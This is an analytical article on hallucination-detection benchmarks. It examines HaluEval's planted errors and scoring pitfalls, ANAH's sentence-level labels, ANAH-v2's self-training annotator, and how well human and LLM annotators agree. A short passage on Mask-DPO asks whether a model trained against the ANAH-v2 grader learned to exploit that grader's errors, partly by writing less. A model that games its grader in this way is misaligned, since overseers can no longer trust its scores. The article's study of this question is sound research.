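Li and colleagues also tried three ways to improve ChatGPT's performance. One, adding facts retrieved from Wikipedia, raised its accuracy on questions from 62.59% to 76.83% but barely helped with dialogue. Another, asking it to reason step by step, lowered its accuracy on questions from 62.59% to 59.58% and raised it on summaries from 58.53% to 61.21%.

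When ChatGPT was also shown the right answer, its accuracy on questions fell to 49.19%, about the same as guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the right and false answers confused it. But a model that had identified the right answer would only need to compare the two, so the result may reflect ChatGPT misinterpreting the prompt more than the difficulty of the items. All three results are for a 2023 model and may not apply to newer ones, many of which reason before answering by default.

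### What to check before quoting a score

Alpaca scored 6.68% on questions, far below the 50% or so that guessing would give. This is probably because it often failed to give a clear "Yes" or "No" and the scoring code counted those replies as wrong. If Alpaca had instead given clear but wrong answers 93% of the time, reversing them would have made it an excellent detector.

*TriEval* (2026) describes a similar failure with multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku gave the right answer and explained it, but scored 0% because the code treated the first letter of each reply as the chosen option. This works for a reply of "A" but not for one that starts with a sentence.

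Test suites also differ in how they treat a model that declines to judge. The hallucination tests in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) generally accept an admission of ignorance as a pass, whereas a strict yes-or-no rule would mark the same reply wrong. Before quoting a HaluEval score, it is worth finding out how many replies the code couldn't interpret and how it scored them.

HaluEval reports ChatGPT's accuracy on chat replies as 79.44% in the main results but 86.22% in the table of improvement methods. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because each reply has only one version, leaving none to pick at random, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable. They may have changed the prompt, the model version or the scoring. The gap matters because always answering "No" scores 80.46%, so whether ChatGPT beats that baseline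 depends on which table is used.

The number of test items can also vary. Li and colleagues tested each model on one version of each generated item, which gives 10,000 items per task. *HalluDial* (2024) counts both versions, which gives 20,000. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, also shows models both versions, one at a time, and reports separate recall for hallucinated and correct texts. The separate figures make it easy to spot a model that calls everything correct, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from one that guesses.

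### How newer models score

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes HaluEval in a much larger set of tests. Its runs of the commercial models date from late 2025. The table compares some of the results with those on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to the platform's 2025 description, a model succeeds on a SimpleQA question if it answers correctly or admits that it doesn't know.

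| Model | HaluEval (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.32 | 17.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.04 | 30.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.97 | 48.08 |
| GPT-4o | 70.07 | 36.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.60 | 36.36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.74 | 44.91 |

ChatGPT averaged 64.5% on the same three tasks in 2023, so GPT-4o's score is only about six points higher, though the prompts may differ. The table consists mostly of older models and small, fast versions of newer ones, so it gives little information about the strongest models of 2026.

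Among these models, high HaluEval scores don't correspond to high SimpleQA scores. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best at recognising planted errors but the worst at avoiding its own. Deniz and colleagues still average the two scores into a single "hallucination" score, which is hard to interpret as a result.

The Qwen3.5 result looks like a fault in the test. Five models in this family, with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, scored between 49.7% and 50.4% on HaluEval. They scored 83–87% on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the text it receives, so they can almost certainly compare a summary with an article. A model of any size would score about 50% on HaluEval if it gave the same answer to every item.

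Some test suites report figures that would show this. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, reports precision, recall, F1 and the share of "Yes" answers as well as accuracy. It uses the 30,000 generated items and leaves out the chat replies. Its documentation lists background knowledge as an input, but the instructions in its sample dialogue prompt mention only the conversation and the response, as in the 2023 test.

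Other studies report results for separate parts of the benchmark. In *HuDEx* (2025), GPT-4o scored 61.9% on summaries, barely better than ChatGPT two years earlier. Its 78.0% on chat replies was the best result in that comparison, but a model that always answered "No" would score higher than that on the full set.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) obtained a better result from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. When checking answers against documents, it caught 67% of HaluEval's false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the right ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues had measured an F1 of only 0.66 for the same model on HaluEval's question-answering part. The two figures use different measures, but they are far enough apart to show that a HaluEval score means little unless the prompt and scoring method are known.

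Researchers now use HaluEval's data for other purposes too. Comet's *Evaluating Opik's Hallucination Metric* shows developers how to test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with HaluEval's labels. In *CHORD* (2026), models answer HaluEval's questions from the background text without seeing the planted answers, so the test covers errors the models make themselves.

*DECK* (2026) also has models answer the questions, and counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer. It takes the reference answers from a subset called "qa_samples". In EvalScope, the subset with that name contains answers for a model to judge, including some planted errors. If *DECK* used the same data, many of its reference answers are false, and a model would lose points for answering correctly. Anyone reusing the data this way should check that the reference field contains only correct answers.

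### What planted errors are good for

Planting errors saves human labour. Writing two versions of each item and choosing between them took at least 90,000 requests to ChatGPT but no human annotators, whereas labelling the 5,000 chat replies took 15,000 human judgements. Each planted error is also paired with a correct answer to the same question, so if a detector accepts "U.S. Highway 60" and rejects "U.S. Highway 70", only the answer can explain the different results. Researchers can also decide in advance how many errors a test contains and of what kinds.

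HaluEval's invented errors come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was given the right answer and asked to change it into a plausible mistake. A model that hallucinates in ordinary use often doesn't have the right answer, so its mistakes may look quite different, particularly in long replies, which the generated question-answering items don't cover. HaluEval 2.0, a later benchmark, examines models' own answers instead.

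Errors that a model is told to write may also share features that make them easy to detect. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024), simple classifiers reached up to 99% accuracy on some HaluEval tasks using word probabilities from another language model, even when that model wasn't given the source text. The classifiers may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style or the length of its answers instead of factual errors.

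HaluEval's errors are artificial. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for plausible errors and then had it select the most convincing ones. Sinha nevertheless calls them "real" hallucinations and contrasts them with "synthetic" ones made by swapping answers between questions. Detectors based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, easily caught the swapped answers. But when set to catch about 95% of HaluEval's false answers, they flagged every right answer too. Sinha concludes that newer chat models make more plausible errors, which such detectors cannot catch. HaluEval can't support that conclusion, because its errors are plausible by design.

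HaluEval is still useful as a quick first test of a detector. If a detector misses many of the planted errors, and the scoring and labels are correct, it probably isn't ready for harder material. A detector that passes still needs testing on errors that models made without being instructed to.

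## How ANAH labels answers sentence by sentence

ANAH contains mistakes that models made while answering ordinary questions, without being told to make any. Nobody knew in advance where the mistakes were, so someone had to find them. Each sentence of an answer has its own label, along with the passage that justifies the label and, where necessary, a correction.

### From a topic to an answer

Ji and colleagues first chose topics, which were people, places, events and things that appear often in books or in lists such as historical timelines. For each topic they found a reference document in Wikipedia, Encyclopaedia Britannica or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. Developers commonly train language models on these sources, so a model that got a question wrong had probably seen the right answer. But ANAH contains few obscure topics, which models tend to know less about.

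In the second stage, a language model wrote ten questions for each topic, using only the reference document. GPT-3.5 removed those that were open-ended or could not be answered from the document, and GPT-4 picked the best three of the rest. This filtering matters for the labels because a lack of support in the document is weak evidence that an answer is hallucinated if the document never covered the question.

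Two models then answered each question. GPT-3.5 received the reference document, while an early version of InternLM-7B, a small open model, answered from memory. This gave Ji and colleagues the mixture of good and bad answers they wanted. They acknowledge that the model and the use of a document always changed together, so any difference between the two sets of answers could come from either.

The resulting dataset has 4,398 answers, containing 6,606 sentences in English and 5,582 in Chinese. Ji and colleagues say it covers over 700 topics, but the topic counts for the two languages add up to 800, perhaps because some topics appear in both.

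### The four labels

In the final stage, each sentence received one of four labels:

| Label | When it applies | What else the annotator records |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | The document supports the sentence | The supporting passage |
| Contradictory | The document conflicts with the sentence | The conflicting passage and a correction |
| Unverifiable | The document offers no support for the sentence | The closest passage and a correction, often a deletion |
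| No fact | The sentence makes no factual claim | Nothing |

One of the questions was about the Persian scholar Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics. The answer had four sentences, and between them they received all four labels:

| Sentence, shortened | Passage in the document | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry | He contributed to mathematics and poetry, and solved cubic equations with geometry | No hallucination | None |
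| He wrote "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", a major work in geometry | A list of his surviving works, including "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" | Contradictory | Replace the title with the one in the list |
| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped develop the decimal system | He contributed to the study of irrational numbers | Unverifiable | Delete the decimal system |
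| "I hope my reply is helpful." | None | No fact | None |

The example also shows how much judgement the labels require. The document says only that Khayyam's surviving works "include" the ones it lists, so it doesn't rule out a treatise on the circumference of a circle. A strict annotator could have called the second sentence unverifiable. The correction replaces the title but keeps the claim that the book was a major work, which the quoted passage doesn't support.

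The third sentence is partly right, since the document does connect Khayyam with the theory of numbers, but one unsupported phrase is enough to give the whole sentence a hallucination label. The correction keeps the part that is right, so identifying exactly which words are wrong requires the corrections as well as the labels.

A "sentence" in ANAH can also be a whole paragraph. The dataset treats one seven-sentence answer about the causes of hallucinations in people as a single unit. GPT-4 found nothing wrong with it, but a human annotator labelled it unverifiable because the document listed epilepsy as a cause but not migraines. The whole paragraph therefore counts as one hallucinated sentence because it includes the words "and migraines". Comparing ANAH's rates with those of a dataset that splits text more finely could therefore be misleading.

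### How GPT-4 and people shared the work

Checking every sentence against a long document is slow, so Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 label the sentences first. A search tool found the part of the document most relevant to each sentence, about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 540 in Chinese. GPT-4 then quoted a passage, chose a label and suggested a correction. If the search had missed the evidence, GPT-4 tried again with six times as much text. Without this second attempt, a poor search could have made a well-supported sentence look unverifiable.

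Human annotators, mostly undergraduates, then revised GPT-4's labels. More experienced annotators reviewed the revisions and sent back comments, sometimes over several rounds. Language-processing experts made the final check. They passed 85% of the work, and the annotators redid the rest. Because people started from GPT-4's labels instead of labelling from scratch, they may have been more likely to accept its mistakes.

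It isn't clear how much time GPT-4's help saved. Ji and colleagues say that annotation usually takes each annotator 20 minutes per answer, and give this as the reason for using GPT-4. In a follow-up paper, *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) give the same figure for annotation with GPT-4's help. At that speed, one annotator would need nearly 1,500 hours to annotate all 4,398 answers.

### Do hallucinations accumulate within an answer?

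Because ANAH labels every sentence, researchers can check whether one hallucination leads to another. Ji and colleagues found that in English, 58.51% of sentences were hallucinated when they came after an earlier hallucination in the same answer, compared with 14.61% when they did not. In Chinese, the figures were 52.54% and 17.2%. They took this as confirmation that hallucinations accumulate, an effect other researchers call snowballing.

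However, the two kinds of answers in ANAH could produce much of this gap without any snowballing. In English, 8.8% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote with a document were hallucinated, compared with 57.0% of those that InternLM-7B wrote without one. (Ji and colleagues state the reverse in their text, but their table is almost certainly right, because they add that the result agrees with research on retrieval-augmented generation.) An early hallucination is therefore a strong sign that InternLM-7B wrote the answer, so the next sentence is likely to be wrong whether or not the first error influenced it.

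A simple calculation, not from the ANAH paper, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose half the answers come from each model, and every sentence is hallucinated independently at that model's rate, *a* for GPT-3.5 and *b* for InternLM-7B. The probability that an answer's second sentence is hallucinated is then (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* + *b*) if the first was hallucinated, and [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)]/(2 − *a* − *b*) if the first was sound. For English, these come to about 51% and 24%, even though the calculation assumes that no sentence affects any other.

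The table compares this calculation with the reported figures, in percent. "After" means that at least one earlier sentence was hallucinated.

| | English, after | English, otherwise | Chinese, after | Chinese, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Ji and colleagues | 58.5 | 14.6 | 52.5 | 17.2 |
| Calculated, one earlier sentence | 50.5 | 24.3 | 53.0 | 36.9 |
| Calculated, three earlier sentences | 47.0 | 13.4 | 49.1 | 28.0 |

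The calculation assumes that Ji and colleagues pooled the two models' answers. They give only one pair of figures per language, so they probably did.

Mixing two models can't fully explain these figures. Under these assumptions, the English figure after a hallucination could not exceed InternLM-7B's rate of 57.0%, but the reported figure is slightly higher. The Chinese figure without an earlier hallucination could not fall below GPT-3.5's rate of 24.1%, but the reported figure is well below it. Snowballing could account for the difference, but so could differences in question difficulty. Opening sentences may also contribute, because they often state only basic facts and the definition seems to place them all in the "otherwise" group, as they have no earlier sentence.

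The obvious next step is to repeat the analysis separately for each model's answers, ideally comparing sentences in the same position. The labels already exist, so this would need no new annotation.

Later experiments on other models tested for snowballing more directly. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then split them into single facts and checked each one. They measured errors relative to the average for the same biography, so that differences in difficulty between subjects couldn't look like snowballing. The correlation between neighbouring errors was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for facts further apart. Even this may be partly due to the splitting, because one wrong detail can produce two wrong facts in a row.

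They also planted errors in the opening sentence and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they moved the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day. The planted errors cut the share of correct facts in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the second sentence, the share went from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was slightly more accurate than before. But little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth, so a more consequential error might have spread further.

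The share of correct facts in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model using up what it knows best. Its accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. A model that runs out of facts it knows well would also hallucinate more often late in an answer, even if earlier hallucinations didn't lead to later ones.

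In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a stronger effect in Qwen3, a family of open models. To reduce the influence of topic difficulty, he looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in an 8-billion-parameter model. The equivalent ratio in ANAH's English data is 4.0, although that ratio counts any earlier sentence, not just the previous claim.

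Chakrabarti then intervened while the models were writing, using a stronger model to score the possible next words. He made a word less likely if the two models' disagreement about it was far from the average. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models, which shows that choices during writing affect later errors. But the stronger model's scores influenced the text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier false claim as cleanly as Zhao and colleagues' planted errors do.

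Some snowballing probably exists, at least in smaller models. The fourfold difference in ANAH is not a good estimate of its size.

### The first annotator models

Ji and colleagues also used their labels to train two types of model that could replace some of the human work. Both are based on InternLM2, a later version of InternLM. One writes out the passage, the label and the correction, as GPT-4 does. The other only picks one of the four labels, which is much faster.

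The larger writing model, with 20 billion parameters, chose the right label for 81.01% of test sentences, compared with 72–76% for the label-only model of the same size. GPT-4 scored 86.97%, but people had produced the correct labels by revising GPT-4's work, which gives GPT-4 an advantage. Without training for this task, the same 20-billion-parameter model scored 63.17% and GPT-3.5 scored 47.94%, partly because models struggled to follow the complicated instructions.

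The reference document turned out to be essential. When the writing model had to judge sentences from memory, its accuracy dropped to about 60%.

The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. Ji and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter annotator on a single version of the instructions and another on several, then tested both with wording not used in training. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points for the annotator trained on one version and 0.4 points for the one trained on several. It is therefore safer to use a trained annotator's original instructions word for word unless it was trained on several versions.

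### How ANAH-v2 produces its own training data

Gu and colleagues then expanded the dataset from 12,188 to 822,520 sentences without further human labelling. They estimated that the original method would have cost $177,237 and taken 65,643 hours for a dataset of that size. Their method used about $4,128 of computing time, though it also depended on the labels people had already made for ANAH.

They began by splitting the annotator's task into three phases:

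1. Decide whether the sentence contains a fact that can be checked. If not, label it "no fact" and stop.
2. Extract the relevant passages from the reference document.
3. Compare the sentence with those passages and choose one of the other three labels.

The original annotator did all of this in one reply. Separating the phases prevents the new annotator from choosing a label first and then finding a passage to fit it. The new annotator doesn't write corrections, so people who need them still have to use the original dataset or its models.

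To expand the data, Gu and colleagues used a version of expectation maximisation, a statistical method for problems in which both the labels and the best model are unknown. It alternates between an E-step, in which the current annotator labels new sentences, and an M-step, in which the researchers train a new annotator on the enlarged dataset. The new annotator then labels the next batch.

The annotator labels each new sentence 32 times in the E-step, with some randomness so that its replies vary. The most common label wins. Among the replies that chose it, a program keeps the one whose quoted passage is most similar to the others. This happened over three stages:

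| Stage | Material added | Source of the new labels | Total sentences | Accuracy on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original ANAH dataset | GPT-4, revised by people | 12,188 | 84.85% |
| 2 | Answers from 13 more models to the same questions | Stage 1 annotator | 209,241 | 88.18% |
| 3 | Answers to questions on 2,372 new topics | Stage 2 annotator | 822,520 | 89.55% |

With only 7 billion parameters, the final annotator scored 89.55%, 2.6 points higher than GPT-4's 86.97%. The test set probably had 660 sentences, because all the accuracies that Gu and colleagues report for their own annotators correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 660. With that many sentences, the margin of error on the annotator's score is about 2.3 points either way, nearly as large as its lead over GPT-4.

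The later scores may also be slightly too high. Gu and colleagues say they kept the test sentences out of training in stage 1, but in stage 2 they collected new answers to ANAH's existing questions. Unless they left out the test questions, the annotator had by then trained on other answers to those questions, along with the relevant documents.

### What voting and repeated labelling contributed

Gu and colleagues attribute the success of the stage 1 annotator to the three phases. It scored 84.85%, compared with 81.01% for the original 20-billion-parameter annotator, using the same human labels and a smaller model. But most of the improvement came from voting over repeated replies during the test. Without voting, it scored 81.67%, less than two points above the original 7-billion-parameter annotator's 79.92%.

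For the later stages, they tested voting separately in its two roles, making the training labels and taking the test. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Where the annotator used voting | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83.94 | 86.67 |
| Only in the test | 84.24 | 88.18 |
| Only in labelling the training data | 85.15 | 88.03 |
| In both | 88.18 | 89.55 |

The final annotator should reach about 88% accuracy on this test when run once per sentence. Running it repeatedly raises accuracy to 89.55% but takes much more computing time.

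Updating the annotator between stages also improved accuracy. When the stage 1 annotator labelled all the new data, the final accuracy was 86.36% instead of 89.55%. This was also lower than the 88.18% at stage 2, when the dataset was a quarter of the size, so adding some 600,000 sentences with weaker labels apparently reduced accuracy.

Gu and colleagues trained each new annotator on all the data collected so far. When they instead continued training the previous annotator on only the new data, accuracy was about two points lower at stage 2 and three points lower at stage 3. This may be because the full dataset still includes the human labels, although they make up only 1.5% of it by stage 3.

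### Can self-training entrench the first annotator's errors?

An annotator that trains on its own labels could learn to repeat its own mistakes. Majority voting corrects occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more consistent, and the next annotator then trains on them. With two possible labels and 31 independent votes, the majority is right about 87% of the time if the annotator picks the right label 60% of the time, but only about 13% of the time if it picks the right label 40% of the time.

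Suppose the first annotator usually labels any title missing from a list of "surviving works" as contradictory, as in the Khayyam example. Most of its 32 replies would give that label, and the label would enter the training data many times. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that expectation maximisation is sensitive to its starting point and that errors in the labels could affect the final annotator.

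The rise in accuracy from 84.85% to 89.55% is evidence that the later annotators did more than copy the first one's mistakes. But the test can't reveal every kind of error. Its labels come from the same revised GPT-4 annotations as the original training data, so an error that people failed to correct would count as correct. It also covers only answers from GPT-3.5 and the early InternLM-7B, while most of the later training data came from other models.

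As further evidence of reliability, Gu and colleagues note that annotators from all three stages ranked the same models as least prone to hallucination. But annotators that learned from each other's labels could agree because they share the same errors. The hallucination rates were less stable. For DeepSeek-67B answering without a document, the stage 2 annotator labeled 33.4% of sentences as hallucinated, while the stage 3 annotator labeled 47.2%.

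Later work by the same group provides a more independent check. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the ANAH-v2 annotator to train Llama 3.1 8B to hallucinate less. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Because the better answer can still contain false sentences and the worse one true sentences, the method uses the annotator's labels to ignore those sentences during training.

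The trained model might learn to exploit any systematic errors in ANAH-v2, and its score would then rise more under ANAH-v2 than under a different grader. The researchers therefore also used FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia. On the same test questions, the share of sentences without hallucinations rose from 49.19% to 77.53% according to ANAH-v2, while the share of supported facts rose from 19.43% to 25.56% according to FActScore.

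The difference is large, but the two graders use different units and FActScore makes many errors. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore matched human annotators' labels on only 70% of facts in biographies, mainly because it relies on a single Wikipedia page. A low FActScore can therefore mean that the page is incomplete. Scores improved under both graders, which suggests that the annotator's labels contain useful information. The researchers conclude that the model didn't seriously exploit the annotator, but these results don't rule out some exploitation.

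Part of the improvement came from writing less. The trained model wrote about 709 sentences on the 177 test questions, down from 937. By FActScore's count, supported facts per answer barely changed, from 5.95 to 5.90, while unsupported facts fell from 21.29 to 18.59. This is useful, but the model had mostly learned to leave out doubtful claims rather than to get more facts right.

A new human-labelled sample would be a better test for entrenched errors. It should include answers from the models and topics added in stages 2 and 3, and human annotators should label them without seeing suggestions from GPT-4 or ANAH-v2. At 20 minutes per answer, 300 answers would take one person about 100 hours.

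## Checking how well people and AI annotators agree

A human-labelled sample can reveal an annotator model's mistakes only if the human labels are reliable. The usual check is to have two or more people label the same items separately and measure how often they agree. Measuring how often the model agrees with people helps show whether it can do some of the labelling instead.

### Why raw agreement misleads

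Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even if neither is paying attention. Suppose two people each flag 10 of 100 sentences at random. They will both pass about 81 sentences and both flag about one, so they will agree on about 82.

A detector can look good for the same reason. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, a detector called SAC3 classed every reply as sound. It found no hallucinations but still had an accuracy of 86–90%.

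Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random, with each using every label as often as they actually did. It equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people who flagged sentences at random would have a kappa of about 0, and SAC3's kappa would be exactly 0.

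Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more annotators. It averages the agreement over all pairs of labels on each item and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels together. The annotators can change from item to item, as long as each item gets the same number of labels. HaluEval needed this version because its three labels per chat reply came from a pool of thirty people.

The 0.811 for HaluEval and the 0.853 that Honovich and colleagues reported for Q²'s dataset are both Fleiss' kappas. The raw agreement behind them was probably almost the same, and HaluEval's kappa is lower because its labels are less balanced. If each HaluEval annotator flagged about 19.5% of replies, two of them would agree by chance on 69%, and a kappa of 0.811 would mean raw agreement of about 94%. About 42% of the replies in Q²'s dataset are inconsistent, so chance agreement is about 51%, and a kappa of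 0.853 would mean raw agreement of about 93%.

When hallucinations are very rare, kappa can be low even if annotators agree on almost every sentence. Suppose two annotators both pass 96 of 100 sentences, flag the same one, and disagree on three. Their raw agreement is 97%, but their kappa is only about 0.39, because with so few flagged sentences, a couple of disagreements have a large effect.

Some researchers therefore report other measures too. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own output, also reports that all three annotators agreed on 81% of items. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. This avoids low scores on unbalanced data but brings back the original problem, because a detector that flags nothing scores 0.90 if 5% of sentences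 are hallucinated. The safest choice is to publish the counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

### A worked example from ANAH

Ji and colleagues published such counts for their two annotator models with 20 billion parameters. These are the results for the model that writes out its evidence:

| Human label | Model: no hallucination | Model: contradictory | Model: unverifiable | Model: no fact | Total |
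|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 806 | 15 | 65 | 3 | 889 |
| Contradictory | 49 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 181 |
| Unverifiable | 90 | 22 | 351 | 2 | 465 |
| No fact | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 953 | 139 | 456 | 15 | 1,563 |

This calculation is not in the ANAH paper. The model and the human labels agree on the 1,267 sentences along the diagonal, or 81.1%. The agreement expected by chance is (889 × 953 + 181 × 139 + 465 × 456 + 28 × 15) / 1,563², or 44.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.811 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444), or 0.66.

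The same method gives these results for the model that only picks a label:

| | Writes out its evidence | Only picks a label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 1,267 of 1,563 (81%) | 1,158 of 1,564 (74%) |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Contradictions labelled correctly | 100 of 181 (55%) | 53 of 181 (29%) |
| Contradictions labelled as sound | 49 of 181 (27%) | 90 of 181 (50%) |
| Sensitivity, any hallucination | 78% | 63% |
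| Specificity, any hallucination | 90% | 89% |

An annotator that always answered "no hallucination" would be right on 57% of these sentences, so 74% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa shows the label-only model's weakness more clearly, but only the per-label results show that it misses most contradictions and marks half of them as sound.

The last two rows treat contradictory and unverifiable sentences as a single class. The writing model does much better on this simpler task, because it labelled 32 of the 81 contradictions it got wrong as unverifiable, which counts as correct here. It could estimate fairly well how many sentences are hallucinated, but less reliably how many contradict the document, since it labelled 139 sentences as contradictions and people labelled 181. A researcher also needs the model's sensitivity and specificity to correct a hallucination rate for its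 labelling errors.

The test contains only 181 contradictions, so the 95% confidence interval for the writing model's 55% runs from about 48% to 62%. The interval should be somewhat wider, because sentences from the same answer tend to resemble each other.

### Agreement does not show that labels are right

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Li and colleagues chose HaluEval's thirty annotators by having a larger group label some test examples and keeping those who agreed most with the researchers. This screens out careless people, but also careful ones who understand the definition of hallucination differently. Q²'s annotators were three of its researchers. In both cases, a different group given only the written instructions might agree less.

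In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed human labels on two sets of news summaries. They looked at cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini or both disagreed with the original label, which came from three experts. When both models disagreed with the label, two new adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other.

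This suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong, but the adjudicators had seen the models' verdicts and reasons. They sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models had flagged an error that the original label did not, but in only 27 of the 40 where both models had found no error. A quoted error may be easier to confirm than the absence of one, or it may just be more persuasive. The review also couldn't find mistakes that the experts and both models shared, because it skipped summaries on which all three agreed.

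High agreement with human annotators can even be a bad sign if the annotators share a bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators, and tries it on simulated labels. When only the humans were biased towards certain labels, a better model agreed with them less. The pass rate for better models fell to about 90% on the new test and the two others in the comparison.

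### How a model's draft influences people

GPT-4 agreed with ANAH's human labels 86.97% of the time overall, but agreement varied widely by label. It was 90% for "no hallucination", 84% for "contradictory", 76% for "unverifiable" and 29% for "no fact". Ji and colleagues attribute the low "no fact" figure to GPT-4 overusing that label, which suggests that each percentage is the share of GPT-4's labels that people kept. "No fact" applies to only about 2% of sentences, so it has little effect on overall agreement.

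In one case, the question asked for three components of how people perceive the risk of crime. GPT-4 labelled the answer "no fact", although the answer defined all three. A human annotator changed the label to "no hallucination" and cited a passage about how conversation, experience and media coverage shape perceptions of risk. The human label was an improvement, but the evidence for it was incomplete because the passage doesn't mention the answer's third component, the perceived benefits and costs of taking precautions.

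ANAH's human annotators revised drafts written by GPT-4, which exposed them to anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first suggestion. Gu and colleagues write that people "tend to not change the pre-annotations", referring to the wording of the quoted passages and corrections. GPT-4's wording scored 86.32 for overlap with the human versions, while the researchers' own final annotator model scored 69.44. When another language model checked whether the document supported the passages, GPT-4 scored 84.39 and the researchers' model scored 86.36. We can therefore infer little about the quality of GPT-4's evidence from its large lead in wording overlap.

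Anchoring probably inflates the 86.97% agreement on labels too, though this evidence doesn't show by how much. To measure the effect, someone would need to compare GPT-4's labels with labels from people who hadn't seen GPT-4's.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports this kind of comparison on a different task. The researchers hired 410 people to mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of people working alone, and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

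The suggestions therefore increased both GPT-4's apparent accuracy and the agreement between people, but neither increase was evidence of better labels. The suggestions also didn't save time. The effect on hallucination labels may well be smaller, because checking a date against a document is less subjective than identifying themes.

People miss many errors in a draft, even on a factual task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules. Deciding whether a claim is contradictory or merely unverifiable also depends on rules, so annotators could easily miss a wrong draft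 label of this kind.

Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct value themselves. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy did not fall. ANAH's procedure creates a similar incentive, because an annotator who accepts GPT-4's "no hallucination" has nothing more to write, while one who changes it to "contradictory" has to supply a correction. Beck and colleagues' experiment can't show how much harm the suggestions did, because every participant saw them.

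*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Two people labelled the emotions in short texts, first with a model's labels in view and then without them. Agreement fell only slightly without the labels, and the work took about 50% longer. With only two annotators and 40 texts in the first round, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A model can also agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, three experts reviewed a model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. The model agreed with the experts 95.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The model may have been more accurate than any of the experts. But the experts would also have agreed with each other about 92% of the time if each had started from the model's labels and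 independently changed 4.3% of them, whether or not those labels were right. Distinguishing these explanations would require experts to label the records without seeing the model's annotations.

### How closely LLM judges match people

Several recent studies compare LLM judges with human annotators on hallucination, and the results vary widely. In *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark, two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled hallucinations at three stages of a model's reasoning. Their kappas with each other were 0.82–0.86, and their average kappas with the LLM judge were 0.79–0.83. In *HALP* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. This figure is raw agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with *ClinHallu*'s kappas.

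*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. One person labelled 900 answers to factual questions, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. The kappa between the two was 0.81, close to the 0.80 in a smaller human study in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). All the automatic methods agreed with the first annotator substantially less than the second annotator did. These methods included seven LLM judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

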